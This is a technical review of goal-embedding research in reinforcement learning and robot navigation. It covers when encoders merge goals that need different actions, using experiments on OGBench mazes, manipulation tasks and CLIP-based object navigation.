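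Success depended much more on Δ_A than on Δ_V. The signs embedding worked well, although it usually did not determine the distance to the goal. The value-only embedding determined this distance exactly but often failed. Among embeddings with Δ_V below 0.2, success rose with I(A;Z | S,V), as the formula suggests. The strength of such correlations depends on how the researchers chose the random embeddings. Hyeon and colleagues claim only that a small Δ_V does not guarantee a small Δ_A.

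We can work out by hand how the distances embedding fails. Suppose the agent is at (1,1), with the red cube one step to its left and the blue cube one step to its right, and must move the red cube to a cell two steps from where it lies. Eight goals in the dataset share this goal's embedding, three for the red cube and five for the blue. The policy therefore goes left with probability 3/8 and right with probability 5/8.

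If the agent goes right, it is standing on the blue cube, but the embedding now puts the target cube two steps away. Only the red cube is that far away, so the agent turns back. At (1,1) it chooses again with the same probabilities. If it always took the most likely action instead, it would step right and back until its time ran out. Either way, it never picks up the wrong cube, because the embedding changes as the agent moves.

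### The same comparison with a simulated robot arm

Hyeon and colleagues then used OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which agents learn from recorded data. Their agent has a high-level policy that proposes an embedding of a subgoal about 25 steps ahead, and a low-level policy that uses the state and this embedding to choose an action. *HIQL* (2023) introduced this design and took the embedding from a network trained to predict values. Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the encoder together with the low-level policy, so the encoder learned whatever helped predict the recorded actions.

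This should work because the training loss equals the policy's error plus an amount that depends only on the data. If the loss is within ε of its minimum possible value, Δ_A is at most ε. This assumes that the recorded actions are the best ones, which the method approximates by giving more weight to actions that increase the value.

The table shows the proportion of attempts that succeeded.

| OGBench task | Encoder trained on values | Encoder trained with the policy |
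|---|---|---|
| Two cubes (cube-double-play) | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Three cubes (cube-triple-play) | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Four cubes (cube-quadruple-play) | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (scene-play) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Cubes, from images (visual-cube) | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Everyday objects, from images (visual-scene) | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The differences were smaller when the data came from noisier behaviour, at 0.25 against 0.29 with two cubes and 0.09 against 0.19 with three. A simpler agent with no subgoals had a success rate of 0.69 on cube-double-play, beating both versions, but only 0.01 with four cubes.

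Poor value estimates do not seem to explain the failures, because the learned values rose consistently along optimal trajectories. Poor subgoals do not fully explain them either, because even when given correct subgoals from an optimal trajectory, the low-level policy did much worse with the encoder trained on values.

Replacing the embedding with the original subgoal, which keeps all the information about the goal, did not solve the problem either. Success on cube-triple-play was 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the encoder trained with the policy. The original subgoal contains everything the low-level policy needs, but the high-level policy has to predict all of it, including irrelevant details. The high-level policy also predicted the new embeddings with a smaller error than the value-based ones (0.45 against 0.66). Part of the improvement may therefore come from easier prediction, although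 the two errors are not strictly comparable because they are measured in different embedding spaces.

### What carries over to contrastive encoders

Hyeon and colleagues trained the failing encoders on values, not contrastively, so their experiments do not show that contrastive encoders merge goals that need different actions. But neither the definition of action-sufficiency nor the decomposition of the policy's error involves the training loss, so if a contrastive encoder merges two such goals, the policy that uses its embeddings faces the same limit.

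The reason for the merger does not carry over to a contrastive critic. A value function scores states, so two goals at the same distance get the same score. A contrastive critic of the form φ(s,a)·ψ(g) also takes the action into account, and a step to the right usually leads to the goal on the right more often than to the one on the left. The ideal contrastive critic can merge two goals only if the same recorded actions preceded both in the same proportions, as when the goals differ only in whether the flickering lamp is on.

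Another experiment by Hyeon and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained an encoder as part of a Q-function, which predicts the value of taking an action. An embedding that preserves the optimal Q-function for every action also determines which action is best, so it is action-sufficient as long as the agent breaks ties between equally good actions consistently. This encoder had success rates of 0.42 with two cubes and 0.32 with three, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for the encoder trained with the policy. Both encoders did much better than the one trained on values.

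A contrastive loss that leaves out the action has no such protection. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analysed losses that make a state's embedding predict future embeddings. In one example, two states have the same next-state probabilities if the agent acts at random, but the best action differs between them. Merging the two states does not make the embeddings worse at predicting the future, but an agent planning with the merged states earned half the possible reward.

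The same researchers proved that an ideal embedding is sufficient for any reward when the loss also includes the action. They studied embeddings of the current state, not of the goal, but the example shows how an embedding trained with a predictive loss can omit a difference that matters for control.

### The case for merging goals

An encoder that never merged anything would have to record every shadow in a photograph of the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* sets two requirements for a goal embedding: it should contain enough information for an optimal policy, and it should discard noise that has no bearing on reaching the goal. In symbols, its list of temporal distances to the goal from every state is

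$$\psi^{\vee}(g)=\big(d^*(s_1,g),\,d^*(s_2,g),\ldots,d^*(s_K,g)\big),\qquad d^*(s,g)=\log_\gamma V^*(s,g)$$

Here s₁ to s_K are all the states. The formula uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so V* equals γ to the power of the distance d*. In a deterministic world, d* is the number of steps on the shortest route.

The proof shows that this list is sufficient by constructing an optimal policy from it. For each action, the policy looks up the distance from each state the action may lead to, then averages γ raised to those distances. This average equals the action's optimal value up to a constant factor, so the policy chooses the action with the highest average.

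The result on noise assumes that each observation comes from a hidden state and that the success test depends only on that state. Two photographs of the same arrangement of objects then have the same list of distances, even if the shadows differ. Merging them is harmless because reaching one always counts as reaching the other.

A full list of distances is impractical in a large world, so the practical version trains two networks whose inner product predicts the optimal value, and uses the goal network's output as the embedding. The researchers compared it with the original goals and with several other encoders on 13 OGBench tasks that did not use images. One of these encoders was contrastive, with positive pairs taken from the same trajectory. Average success rates depended on how the agent then learned its policy:

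| Method for learning the policy | Original goal (%) | Contrastive encoder (%) | Dual encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 34 | 15 | 41 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Imitation | 20 | 23 | 23 |

Encoding goals with the contrastive encoder led to much lower success rates than using the original goals under value learning, but slightly higher rates under imitation. These rates cannot show whether the encoder merged goals that required different actions.

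The dual encoder was also more robust when the researchers added random noise to the goals during testing. Only some of its benefits come from discarding information. Results on the Lights Out puzzle suggest that the arrangement of the embeddings can also help a policy learn. Agents learned faster from exact distances to 64 randomly chosen boards than from the original board, even though the distances still gave each board its own embedding. Researchers have also tested this idea with exact distances in mazes.

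With image goals, every learned encoder, including the dual one, failed completely on two button puzzles, while agents that used the original images succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. Merged goals are probably not the cause, because an agent without a special goal encoder also failed completely when it processed the current image and the goal image separately before combining them.

### One distance or all of them

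Hyeon and colleagues show that an embedding that preserves the value only at the current state can still merge goals that need opposite actions. The dual embedding always allows an optimal policy because it consists of the temporal distances to the goal from every state, and temporal distance is the value in another form.

For example, take the positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their distances to a goal at +1 are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, and their distances to a goal at −1 are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two lists agree only at position 0. An agent at 0 that has the full list can check the distance listed for position +1. It should go right if that distance is 0 and left if it is 2.

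*HIQL* proves this more generally for deterministic environments. If an embedding ψ(g), computed from the goal alone, determines the optimal value at every state, it also determines the best action. The embedding stays the same when the agent moves, so the policy can use it to compare the values of the possible next states. The proof for dual embeddings extends the result to stochastic environments by averaging the values over those states.

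A state-dependent embedding ψ(s,g) only has to preserve the value at s. To find the value at a neighbouring state s′, the policy would need ψ(s′,g), a different vector that it does not yet have. The embedding |s − g| can therefore satisfy value-sufficiency without showing which direction the goal is in. *HIQL* used a state-dependent embedding in its experiments because it performed better than a goal-only one, so its theorem did not cover the version that Hyeon and colleagues tested.

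Requiring a goal-only embedding to preserve the value at every state limits which goals it can merge. Under the −1 reward, the value is 0 only when the agent has reached its goal. If the embedding merges g₁ and g₂ but still determines every value, then the value for g₂ must also be 0 at g₁, so reaching g₁ must count as reaching g₂. Hyeon and colleagues conclude that if every state counts as a separate goal, such an embedding cannot merge any goals and has to keep every irrelevant detail.

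The dual embedding avoids this because its success test doesn't depend on the noise. If the test doesn't check a randomly flickering lamp, the exact embedding merges "lamp on" with "lamp off". If someone asks for the lamp to be off and the test checks for that, the exact embedding keeps the two goals apart. An ideal contrastive encoder's loss uses no success test, so the encoder would merge the goals in both cases if nothing in the data predicted the lamp.

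State-dependent embeddings also have advantages, because they can give the goal's position relative to the agent and discard different details at different moments. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, point out that a goal-only encoder has to use the same mapping in every state, while a state-dependent one can vary it. They added a module that adjusts a dual embedding to the agent's current state. This improved performance on all but one of the navigation tasks that did not use images, but on object manipulation and puzzles it matched or fell below the unadjusted embedding. Most of the improvement remained when they removed the part of the module that emphasised differences between the state and the goal, so it is unclear how much those differences helped.

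### When the agent reliably reaches the wrong goal

The policy that fits the data best, given an embedding z, is

$$\pi(a\mid s,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[P^*(a\mid s,G)\mid s,z\big]$$

where P*(a | s,G) is the probability of action a under the optimal policy for goal G. In other words, the policy averages the best actions for all the goals that share the embedding, giving more weight to goals that are common in the data at that state. Hyeon and colleagues used this formula to test embeddings, but it also lets us work out when a merger leads an agent reliably to the wrong place.

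Suppose a robot drives along a corridor to a junction, with a depot on the right and an office on the left. A goal-only encoder gives the two destinations the same embedding, and 90% of the training trips with that embedding went to the depot. At the junction, the policy therefore gives turning right a probability of 0.9. If the robot always takes the most likely action, it goes to the depot even when someone sends it to the office.

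After the junction, the robot's position tells the policy which way to continue. Let w be the depot's share of the training examples at state s. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{p(\text{depot})}{p(\text{office})}\cdot\frac{p(s\mid\text{depot})}{p(s\mid\text{office})}$$

Before the junction, trips to both destinations pass through the same positions, so the last ratio is 1 and w = 0.9. If every depot trip passes through a given position in the right-hand branch but only one office trip in 50 does, the odds are 9 × 50 = 450 to 1 and w is 0.998. If both destinations were equally common, w would still be 0.98. So once the robot has turned right, it drives competently to the depot, whichever destination it was given.

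Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a similar error in models that learn from an expert. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and the expert has been told which, so it always opens that one. A model that imitates the expert without this information picks a box at random. In the training data, the expert's choice always revealed where the prize was. If the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it predicts with certainty that its box holds the prize, although the true chance is one half.

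At the junction, the robot's position stands in for the expert's choice. In the data, being in the right-hand branch was good evidence that the destination was the depot. It is no longer good evidence if the robot entered that branch because its policy could not distinguish the destinations.

The result also depends on how the policy turns probabilities into actions. The table shows what happens when someone sends the robot to the office.

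| How the policy chooses | Training shares 90% and 10% | Equal training shares |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the likeliest action | Always goes to the depot | Small errors in the network decide |
| Draws at random, and one step settles the direction | Goes to the depot 90% of the time | Goes to the depot 50% of the time |
| Draws at random at every step, and needs a lead of three steps | Goes to the depot 99.9% of the time, after 3.7 steps on average | Goes to the depot 50% of the time, after 9 steps on average |
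| Averages steering angles of 45° right and 45° left | Steers 36° to the right | Drives straight ahead into the wall |

The row with a lead of three steps describes a wide junction, where the robot's position doesn't indicate the destination until it has moved three steps to one side. With equal shares, the robot moves back and forth at the junction and then continues down whichever branch it happens to reach. With unequal shares, repeated draws favour the common destination more strongly than a single draw does, because the robot would need a long run of unlikely choices to reach the office.

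Some robot policies have mechanisms to stop dithering. *IMLE Policy* (2025) notes that a policy which draws its actions independently at each step may switch between valid behaviours, and picks the new plan that best matches the previous one. *ElevateHead* (2026) draws one option at the first real choice and keeps it for the rest of the episode. These mechanisms help when any of the options would achieve the goal. With merged goals, however, only one option is right, so a mechanism like this would replace visible dithering with a steady trip to what may be the wrong place.

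The averaging in the last row occurs in policies that minimise squared error or can represent only one peak of probability. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, point out that the average of several valid actions is usually not valid. Averaging may have contributed to the failures on OGBench but does not fully explain them. When Hyeon and colleagues used policies that could represent several separate actions, success on cube-triple-play was still 0.15 with the encoder trained on values and 0.45 with the one trained with the policy.

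For the agent to reliably reach the wrong goal, the two goals must also stay merged for the whole trip. A goal-only encoder keeps them merged because its embedding of a goal never changes. With a state-dependent encoder, the embeddings may separate as soon as the agent moves, as they did with the two cubes.

An agent whose embedding gives the exact distance to its goal may keep going the wrong way, but it will not mistake the wrong goal for the right one. Suppose an agent on the number line is at 0 with a goal of −3, its embedding is |s − g|, and most goals in its data lie to the right. The embedding is 3, as it would be for a goal of +3, so the agent goes right. When it reaches +3, the embedding is 6 rather than 0, so it does not stop there.

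Δ_A does not show which goals the agent gets worse at reaching. At the junction, it is 0.69 when the destinations are equally common, 0.33 when the shares are 90% and 10%, and only 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. But in the last two cases, a policy that takes the most likely action fails on every trip to the office. These failures are easy to miss in the overall success rate, which is still 90% or 99% if the tests follow the training shares.

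### When merged goals share the best action

If two merged goals have the same best actions in a given state, averaging them doesn't change what the agent does there, whatever their shares. For example, if the depot and the office were behind the same door, the robot could treat them as one goal until it reached the door. A state-dependent encoder could merge them before the door and separate them after it. A goal-only encoder has to keep them separate from the start if their routes differ after the door.

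Such a merger is harmless to an agent that already has the right policy, but it can interfere with learning one. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) examines this with states instead of goals. The agent starts at a fork. Going right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to a state where the best action gives 0.7, for a total of 0.2. Going left gives −0.7 and leads to a state where the best action gives 1, for a total of 0.3.

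The best action is the same in both of the later states, so training a network to choose actions does little to make it distinguish them. But if the network merges them, it cannot learn that one is worth more than the other, and it chooses the lower-penalty step to the right. In a version where each action consisted of two symbols, 46 of 50 training runs failed when the two states shared their best actions, compared with 5 of 50 when they did not.

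An encoder trained only through a policy might similarly merge a near goal with a far one in the same direction. The policy would still start in the right direction, but a planner could not use the embedding to choose the nearer goal.

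## Mazes where scrambled goal codes work as well as exact ones

An encoder can badly distort the distances between goals while still giving every goal its own vector. In September 2026, Sakib and colleagues measured how much this distortion affects agents in mazes. They replaced learned goal embeddings with exact ones, then with increasingly corrupted ones, and finally with random numbers.

### Exact codes for five mazes

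Their agents learned from recorded data in five OGBench tasks. A point moves through a medium or large maze (pointmaze), a four-legged robot walks through a medium or large maze (antmaze), and a humanoid robot walks through a medium one (humanoidmaze). The baseline was the learned dual embedding, which describes a goal by how long it takes to reach it from other states. In a maze, a computer can find these distances exactly:

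1. Draw 256 states from the data as landmarks (64 in pointmaze).
2. Divide the maze into cells and use a breadth-first search to find the shortest path from each landmark to each cell.
3. Look up the cell that contains the goal, and use that cell's list of distances as the goal's code.

Sakib and colleagues gave these codes to two learning algorithms. GCIVL learns the value of each state for each goal, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the value. CRL is a version of contrastive reinforcement learning that classifies each pair separately as real or random. In CRL, the code goes to the policy and to the critic's contrastive goal encoder, so the experiments changed that encoder's input, not its output.

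The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over two to eight training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Learned code | Exact code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| pointmaze-large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| antmaze-medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| antmaze-large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
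| humanoidmaze-medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
| pointmaze-medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| pointmaze-large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| antmaze-medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| antmaze-large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine intervals include zero. If the codes were equally good everywhere, the chance of three or more independent intervals excluding zero would be below 1%, so some of the differences are probably real. But they do not consistently favour the exact code.

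The clearest exception is the 19.5-point gain for contrastive learning on pointmaze-medium. The goal code also seems to matter on this task in *Dual Goal Representations*, where success with CRL ranged from 0% to 55% depending on the goal encoder.

### Corrupting the distances

Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact distances, with a standard deviation σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Gaussian corruption changed all the distances, while far-field corruption changed only the largest quarter. They drew the noise only once, so each goal kept the same code throughout training.

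To measure the damage, they used each code to estimate the distance from a state s to a goal g:

$$\hat d(s,g)=\min_i\big[d(a_i,s)+\varphi_i(g)\big]$$

Here d(aᵢ,s) is the true distance between landmark aᵢ and the state, and φᵢ(g) is the goal code's entry for that landmark. Their sum is the length of a route through the landmark, and the minimum is the length of the shortest such route. The estimates were then checked for how well they ranked pairs of states and goals by true distance.

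Under the strongest far-field corruption, the rank correlation stayed at 0.997 for the nearest quarter of pairs but fell from 1.00 to −0.41 for the furthest quarter, so the code tended to rank distant goals in reverse. Yet success on antmaze-large fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL. Across all 16 combinations of algorithm, corruption and noise level, average success stayed within 7.6 points of the uncorrupted result, and every interval for the difference included zero. Sakib and colleagues do not claim that corruption has no effect, because several intervals extended beyond the five-point tolerance they had set.

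The reversed ranking may exaggerate how much information the noise destroyed. Suppose a goal is 30 steps from a landmark beside the agent, and noise lowers the entry for that landmark to 14. Taking the minimum will tend to select this entry because it is too low. A neural network can combine the entries in other ways, such as averaging, which would reduce independent noise of 8 steps to about one step across 64 entries.

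### A random code for each cell

The random code avoids this problem because it contains no distances. Sakib and colleagues gave each cell its own list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the code's rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004. With GCIVL on antmaze-large, the success rate was 31.9% for the random code, 30.0% for the exact code and 32.2% for the learned one.

Random codes lose the maze's geometry but still distinguish its cells. Two codes of 256 independent numbers, each with variance 1, are typically √512 ≈ 22.6 apart. The antmaze-large table has 736 cells, and even the closest of their 270,480 pairs would be about 18 apart, so the random codes have no goal aliasing. They also have no dimensional collapse, because their variances along the 256 principal directions would all lie between about 0.17 and 2.5.

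Merging two cells, by contrast, could leave nearly all the other distances correct while making two goals impossible to tell apart. The experiment shows that losing geometry can do very little harm, but it does not test the effect of merging goals.

The agent can probably manage without geometry in the codes because it has enough data to learn each code as an arbitrary label. The dataset contains a million steps, or about 1,360 per cell, and training draws about a billion goals from it. If two cells shared a code, more data would not let the agent tell them apart as goals.

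Geometry may matter more when there are too many goals to learn one by one. Exact distances helped in the Lights Out experiment in *Dual Goal Representations*, where the smaller puzzle had 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) possible boards and the data contained a million steps. However, the agents received distance codes for both the current board and the goal, so the gain may not have come from the goal code.

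### Do goals in the same cell share a code?

Random goal codes work as well as exact ones in these mazes because both depend only on the cell. Both therefore merge some goals, including all those that differ only in the robot's posture. Merging postures is harmless here because *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines success in the mazes only by the distance to the goal location.

Whether merging positions matters depends on the size of the cells relative to the success radius, the distance from the goal at which an attempt counts as a success. With a success radius of 1 unit, the centre of a cell 1 unit wide would be at most 0.71 units from any goal inside it, so a robot that walked to the centre would always succeed. If the cell were 4 units wide, the robot would succeed for only about 20% of possible goal positions.

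Sakib and colleagues do not give the width of the cells in their table. The maze's squares appear to be about 4 units wide, and the 736 cells are probably subdivisions of them. Even if the cells are wide, the benchmark could hide the merger, because an attempt succeeds as soon as the robot comes within the success radius. A robot could reach the goal by wandering around the right cell, even if its goal code did not specify the exact location.

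Goals in the same cell usually share most of their route, so the result provides little evidence about mergers between distant cells, where the robot would have to choose between different routes.

### Some learned encoders did lower success

Some learned encoders greatly reduced performance, although the random code did no measurable harm. The table shows success rates, in percent, from *Dual Goal Representations*.

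| Task and algorithm | Original goal | Bottleneck encoder | Contrastive encoder | Dual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-medium, GCIVL | 78 | 69 | 3 | 76 |
| antmaze-medium, GCIVL | 71 | 68 | 22 | 75 |
| antmaze-large, GCIVL | 16 | 9 | 22 | 28 |
| antmaze-large, CRL | 87 | 8 | 71 | 87 |

The bottleneck encoder adds noise to its embeddings, and its loss penalises it for carrying information about the goal. Too much noise or too strong a penalty would make the embeddings of different goals overlap. If agents can manage without correct distances, one plausible explanation for the largest drops is that agents could no longer tell some goals apart.

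Nobody measured how many goals these encoders merged. Sakib and colleagues report results for the random goal code only with GCIVL on antmaze-large, where the contrastive encoder did no worse than the original goal. The scale of an embedding may matter too. Rescaling the exact codes to length one raised GCIVL's average success on antmaze-large from 30.0% to 41.8%, but there were only three runs and the interval for the difference included zero.

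### When the agent does not know where it is

The same codes had a much larger effect when Sakib and colleagues used them to describe the agent's own position. They added the code of the agent's current cell to its usual observation. On antmaze-large, the usual observation has 29 numbers, and only two of them give the agent's position.

| Addition to the agent's observation | Success on antmaze-large with GCIVL (%) |
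|---|---|
| None, with the learned goal code | 32.2 |
| Exact code of the current cell | 64.7 |
| Random code of the current cell | 71.5 |
| Exact code with the strongest far-field corruption | 77.6 |
| Exact code with the strongest Gaussian corruption | 84.5 |
| Position features, with the learned goal code | 83.9 |

Position features need no map of the maze. They turn the agent's coordinates, x, into 256 extra numbers, sin(2πBx) and cos(2πBx), where B is a fixed matrix of random frequencies. If the frequencies have standard deviation ς, the expected squared distance between the features of two positions δ units apart is

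$$256\left(1-e^{-2\pi^2\varsigma^2\delta^2}\right)$$

The lowest frequencies, with ς = 0.025, worked best. At this setting, positions 1 unit apart have features about 1.8 apart, and positions 4 units apart have features about 6.8 apart. With ς = 0.4, which worked worst, positions 1 unit apart have features about 15.7 apart, close to the typical maximum of 16, so the features separate positions but no longer show which ones are near each other. Some information about distance therefore seems to help here, even though random cell codes did at least as well as exact ones.

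These results fit the earlier account of soft aliasing, in which a policy has trouble giving different outputs for similar inputs. Standardising the two coordinates, which brings positions closer together in the input, lowered success from 32.2% to 7.1%. Doubling the width of the policy network made no difference. Sakib and colleagues still regard the exact mechanism as unknown.

Confusing two positions should cause different failures from confusing two goals. A robot whose policy cannot tell two junctions apart may turn the wrong way at one of them whenever the route to its goal requires different turns at the two. It may get stuck or go round in circles, but nothing would lead it to settle at another goal, because its goal code is still correct. This looks more like incompetence than goal misgeneralization. With merged goals, the robot could navigate well from every starting point and still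 go to the wrong place.

Better information about the agent's position can also make the goal code more useful. With position features, the agent succeeded 71.0% of the time using the original goal and 83.9% of the time using the learned code.

How the network receives the goal code also matters. Most of the experiments joined the code to the observation, but Sakib and colleagues also tried cross-attention, in which the current state determines the weight given to each landmark's distance. When both the policy and the value network used cross-attention, success was 63.2% with exact codes and 36.1% with learned ones. The small effect of goal geometry in the main experiments may therefore depend partly on how those networks received the codes.

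### Few goals, few runs and only mazes

Each task has only five test goals, with slight random changes between attempts. If an encoder merged 1% of cells with distant ones, there would be about a 5% chance of affecting any of five randomly placed test goals. Even if one goal were affected, average success could fall by at most 20 points. A high average therefore cannot rule out serious aliasing elsewhere in the maze.

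Some comparisons also rest on very few runs, since each corrupted code had only two outside antmaze-large. On pointmaze-large with CRL, success was 43.0% with exact codes and between 14.7% and 31.5% with far-field corruption. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this difference because results varied so much between runs. But it is in the same direction as the gain on pointmaze-medium, so contrastive learning may depend more on goal geometry in these simpler mazes.

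All the agents received numerical states, not images. Changing how agents receive information about their position improved results elsewhere, but not in pointmaze, where coordinates already make up much of the observation, or in manipulation. Cross-attention lowered success by 3.6 points on a task with one cube and did not help on a task with everyday objects.

Goal codes may also matter more in manipulation than in mazes. In *Dual Goal Representations*, replacing the original goal with the dual embedding raised GCIVL's success rate from 35% to 60% with two cubes, and from 46% to 72% with everyday objects. A single pair of coordinates can't locate everything a robot arm must move, and several objects can be arranged in far more ways than a maze has cells.

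### An experiment that merges cells on purpose

A simple way to test the loss of identity would be to give two cells the same random code, leave every other code unchanged, and retrain the agent. The pairs should include neighbouring cells, distant cells that share most of their route, and cells in opposite directions from a junction. Researchers should also vary how often each cell appears as a goal in the data.

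The researchers would then send the agent to A from many starting points and record whether it reached A, B or neither. The usual test is unsuitable because it ends as soon as the agent passes close to the requested goal, even if the agent was heading elsewhere. Each attempt should instead run for a fixed time and record where the agent goes and where it stays. If an agent sent to A reached B as quickly and reliably as an unmerged agent sent to B, it would be competently reaching the wrong goal.

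GCIVL might favour whichever merged goal is nearer. Its loss penalises underestimates of value nine times as heavily as overestimates. If A and B were equally common and had values of −20 and −60 at some position, a single shared estimate would settle at −24, close to the nearer goal's value. Actions that approach the nearer goal would then tend to get more weight when the policy learns to imitate the data. Starting the robot closer to A in some tests and closer to B in others would check this.

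The researchers could also bring the codes together gradually by replacing B's code with a mixture of the two. With a mixture of 90% A and 10% B, for example, the codes would be about 2.3 apart instead of 22.6. This would show how close two codes can be before the agent confuses them. OGBench has versions of these tasks in which the goal is only a position, so posture would not complicate the comparison. One training run takes two to 12 hours on a single graphics card, so 40 runs would take 80 to 480 hours.

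## Robots that find the right kind of object but the wrong one

The agents in those mazes received their goals as positions. A household robot is more likely to get a photograph or a sentence, which many systems turn into a vector with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million images with their captions. If the goal is a particular chair, the resulting embedding usually captures that it is a chair but much less reliably captures which one.

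### CLIP as a goal encoder

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. InfoNCE trains them to give each image a high cosine similarity to its own caption and a low one to the other captions in the batch. A photograph of a sink and the words "bathroom sink" therefore get similar vectors, so either can specify the goal.

In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) used this to train an agent without labelled objects. They took pictures at random places in 800 scanned buildings and encoded each one with CLIP's image encoder. They then trained a policy to reach the spot where the camera had stood, with the embedding as its only information about the goal. For the test, they used CLIP's text encoder to encode the name of an object, such as "sofa". In one set of buildings, the agent found an object of that kind in 31.3% of attempts, compared with 11.3% for the previous best method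 of this type.

Majumdar and colleagues expected CLIP to keep what a caption might mention, such as a sofa in a living room, and to drop details such as the exact pattern of a wooden floor. Merging goals that differ only in such details helps the method when any sofa will do. If the goal is one particular sofa, the embedding may no longer be action-sufficient.

A robot can also use CLIP to decide when to stop. A system called CLIP on Wheels explores a building by a fixed rule and measures how well its view matches the goal. When the match exceeds a threshold, the robot goes to that place and stops. If two objects have similar embeddings, both may exceed the threshold.

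### Why captions leave two chairs alike

An ideal CLIP encoder can merge two photographs if people would caption them in the same ways and equally often. This is the earlier condition for merging, with captions in place of state–action pairs.

Suppose a batch contains photographs of two kitchen chairs, both captioned "a wooden chair in a kitchen". Each photograph scores the same with both captions, so the probability of its true partner cannot exceed one half. Separating two merged goals lowered the loss in the batch of three pushes, but moving these two photographs apart does not, because their captions are still identical.

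Captions sometimes mention a distinguishing detail. If one caption in 50 mentioned that a chair had a torn seat, separating the two chairs could reduce the loss by up to log 2 in 2% of cases, or about 0.014 on average, and only in batches that contained both chairs. Training therefore gives the encoder only a weak incentive to represent the tear, though it doesn't force the encoder to discard it.

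With written goals, the text encoder may be at fault instead. Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell which of two pictures better fitted a description such as "larger animal" in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*. It was right 52% to 55% of the time on four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training CLIP on descriptions of the differences between pictures raised its accuracy to between 59% and 68%. The image embeddings stayed fixed throughout, so they must already have contained information about some of these differences.

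### Finding the object in the photograph

*Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that have to find one particular object. The robot starts in an unfamiliar simulated home with a photograph of a chair, couch, plant, bed, toilet or television. To succeed, it must issue a stop command within a metre of that object, within 1,000 steps. Passing the goal without stopping doesn't count as success, although it does in the OGBench mazes.

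At every step, the robot compares its camera image with the photograph. If they match well enough, it heads for the object. Otherwise, it keeps exploring. Krantz and colleagues varied how the robot compares the images. CLIP and ResNet (a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs) reduce each image to a single vector, and the robot computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Keypoint matching finds many distinctive points in each image, describes each point with its own vector, and pairs up the points that correspond.

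| Method of comparison | Success (%) | Attempts that used all 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.7 | 91.7 |
| ResNet | 13.8 | 85.7 |
| Keypoints | 48.8 | 32.7 |
| Perfect recognition and location of the object | 84.5 | 8.9 |

In the first three rows, the robot went to the nearest visible object of the right category after a match. Sending it to the matched points on the object instead raised the success rate with keypoints to 56.1%.

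CLIP and ResNet failed to tell individual objects apart, but this seldom led the robot to stop at the wrong one. With CLIP, the robot usually failed to recognise its goal. It used up all its steps in 92% of attempts, so it could have stopped early at a wrong object in at most 8%.

The way Krantz and colleagues set the thresholds helps explain this. For each method, they compared 2,270 photographs of 121 objects with one another and chose the threshold with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Only about 1% of these pairs would show the same object. A threshold that accepted 90% of the true pairs and 5% of the false ones would therefore have a precision of 15% and an F-measure of 0.26. A threshold that accepted 30% of the true pairs and 0.1% of the false ones would have a higher F-measure, 0.43. An encoder that separates objects badly therefore tends to get a strict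 threshold, so the robot fails to recognize its goal and walks past it.

A looser threshold would probably not have solved the problem, since lowering the threshold for ResNet did not improve its results. When two objects have similar embeddings, a robot with a looser threshold finds more goals but also arrives at the wrong object more often.

Keypoint matching also sometimes sent the robot to the wrong place. Krantz and colleagues examined 100 failures of their full system. In 41, the robot saw the goal but didn't recognise it, and in 23 it accepted a false match. In another 13, it never saw the goal while exploring. The rest were errors in locating the object or planning a route. False matches affected about 10% of all attempts. They often occurred because the robot correctly recognised part of the photograph's background, not because it confused two similar objects.

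The background can also help a robot find the right object. In one attempt, the robot found the right dining chair among several identical ones by matching points across the whole photograph. An encoder that represented only the chair could not have told the chairs apart.

### What happens when a robot merges every object of a kind

In *GOAT*, Chang, Gervet and colleagues (2023) tested a four-legged robot in nine real homes. The robot stores pictures of the objects it passes and searches them whenever it gets a new goal. In one version, it treated every goal as a category and went to the nearest object of that kind, so all the beds in a home were the same goal.

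| Form of the goal | Success, full system (%) | Success, objects of each kind merged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Category name | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Photograph | 86.4 | 28.6 |
| Description | 68.2 | 27.6 |

The merger did not affect the robot's ability to find and reach objects of a given kind. If it reached an object of the right kind about as often when its goal was a photograph, it must have reached the wrong one in about 65% of those attempts. The researchers imposed the merger by hand, so the result shows what a complete merger would do to a capable robot, but not how often a learned encoder causes one.

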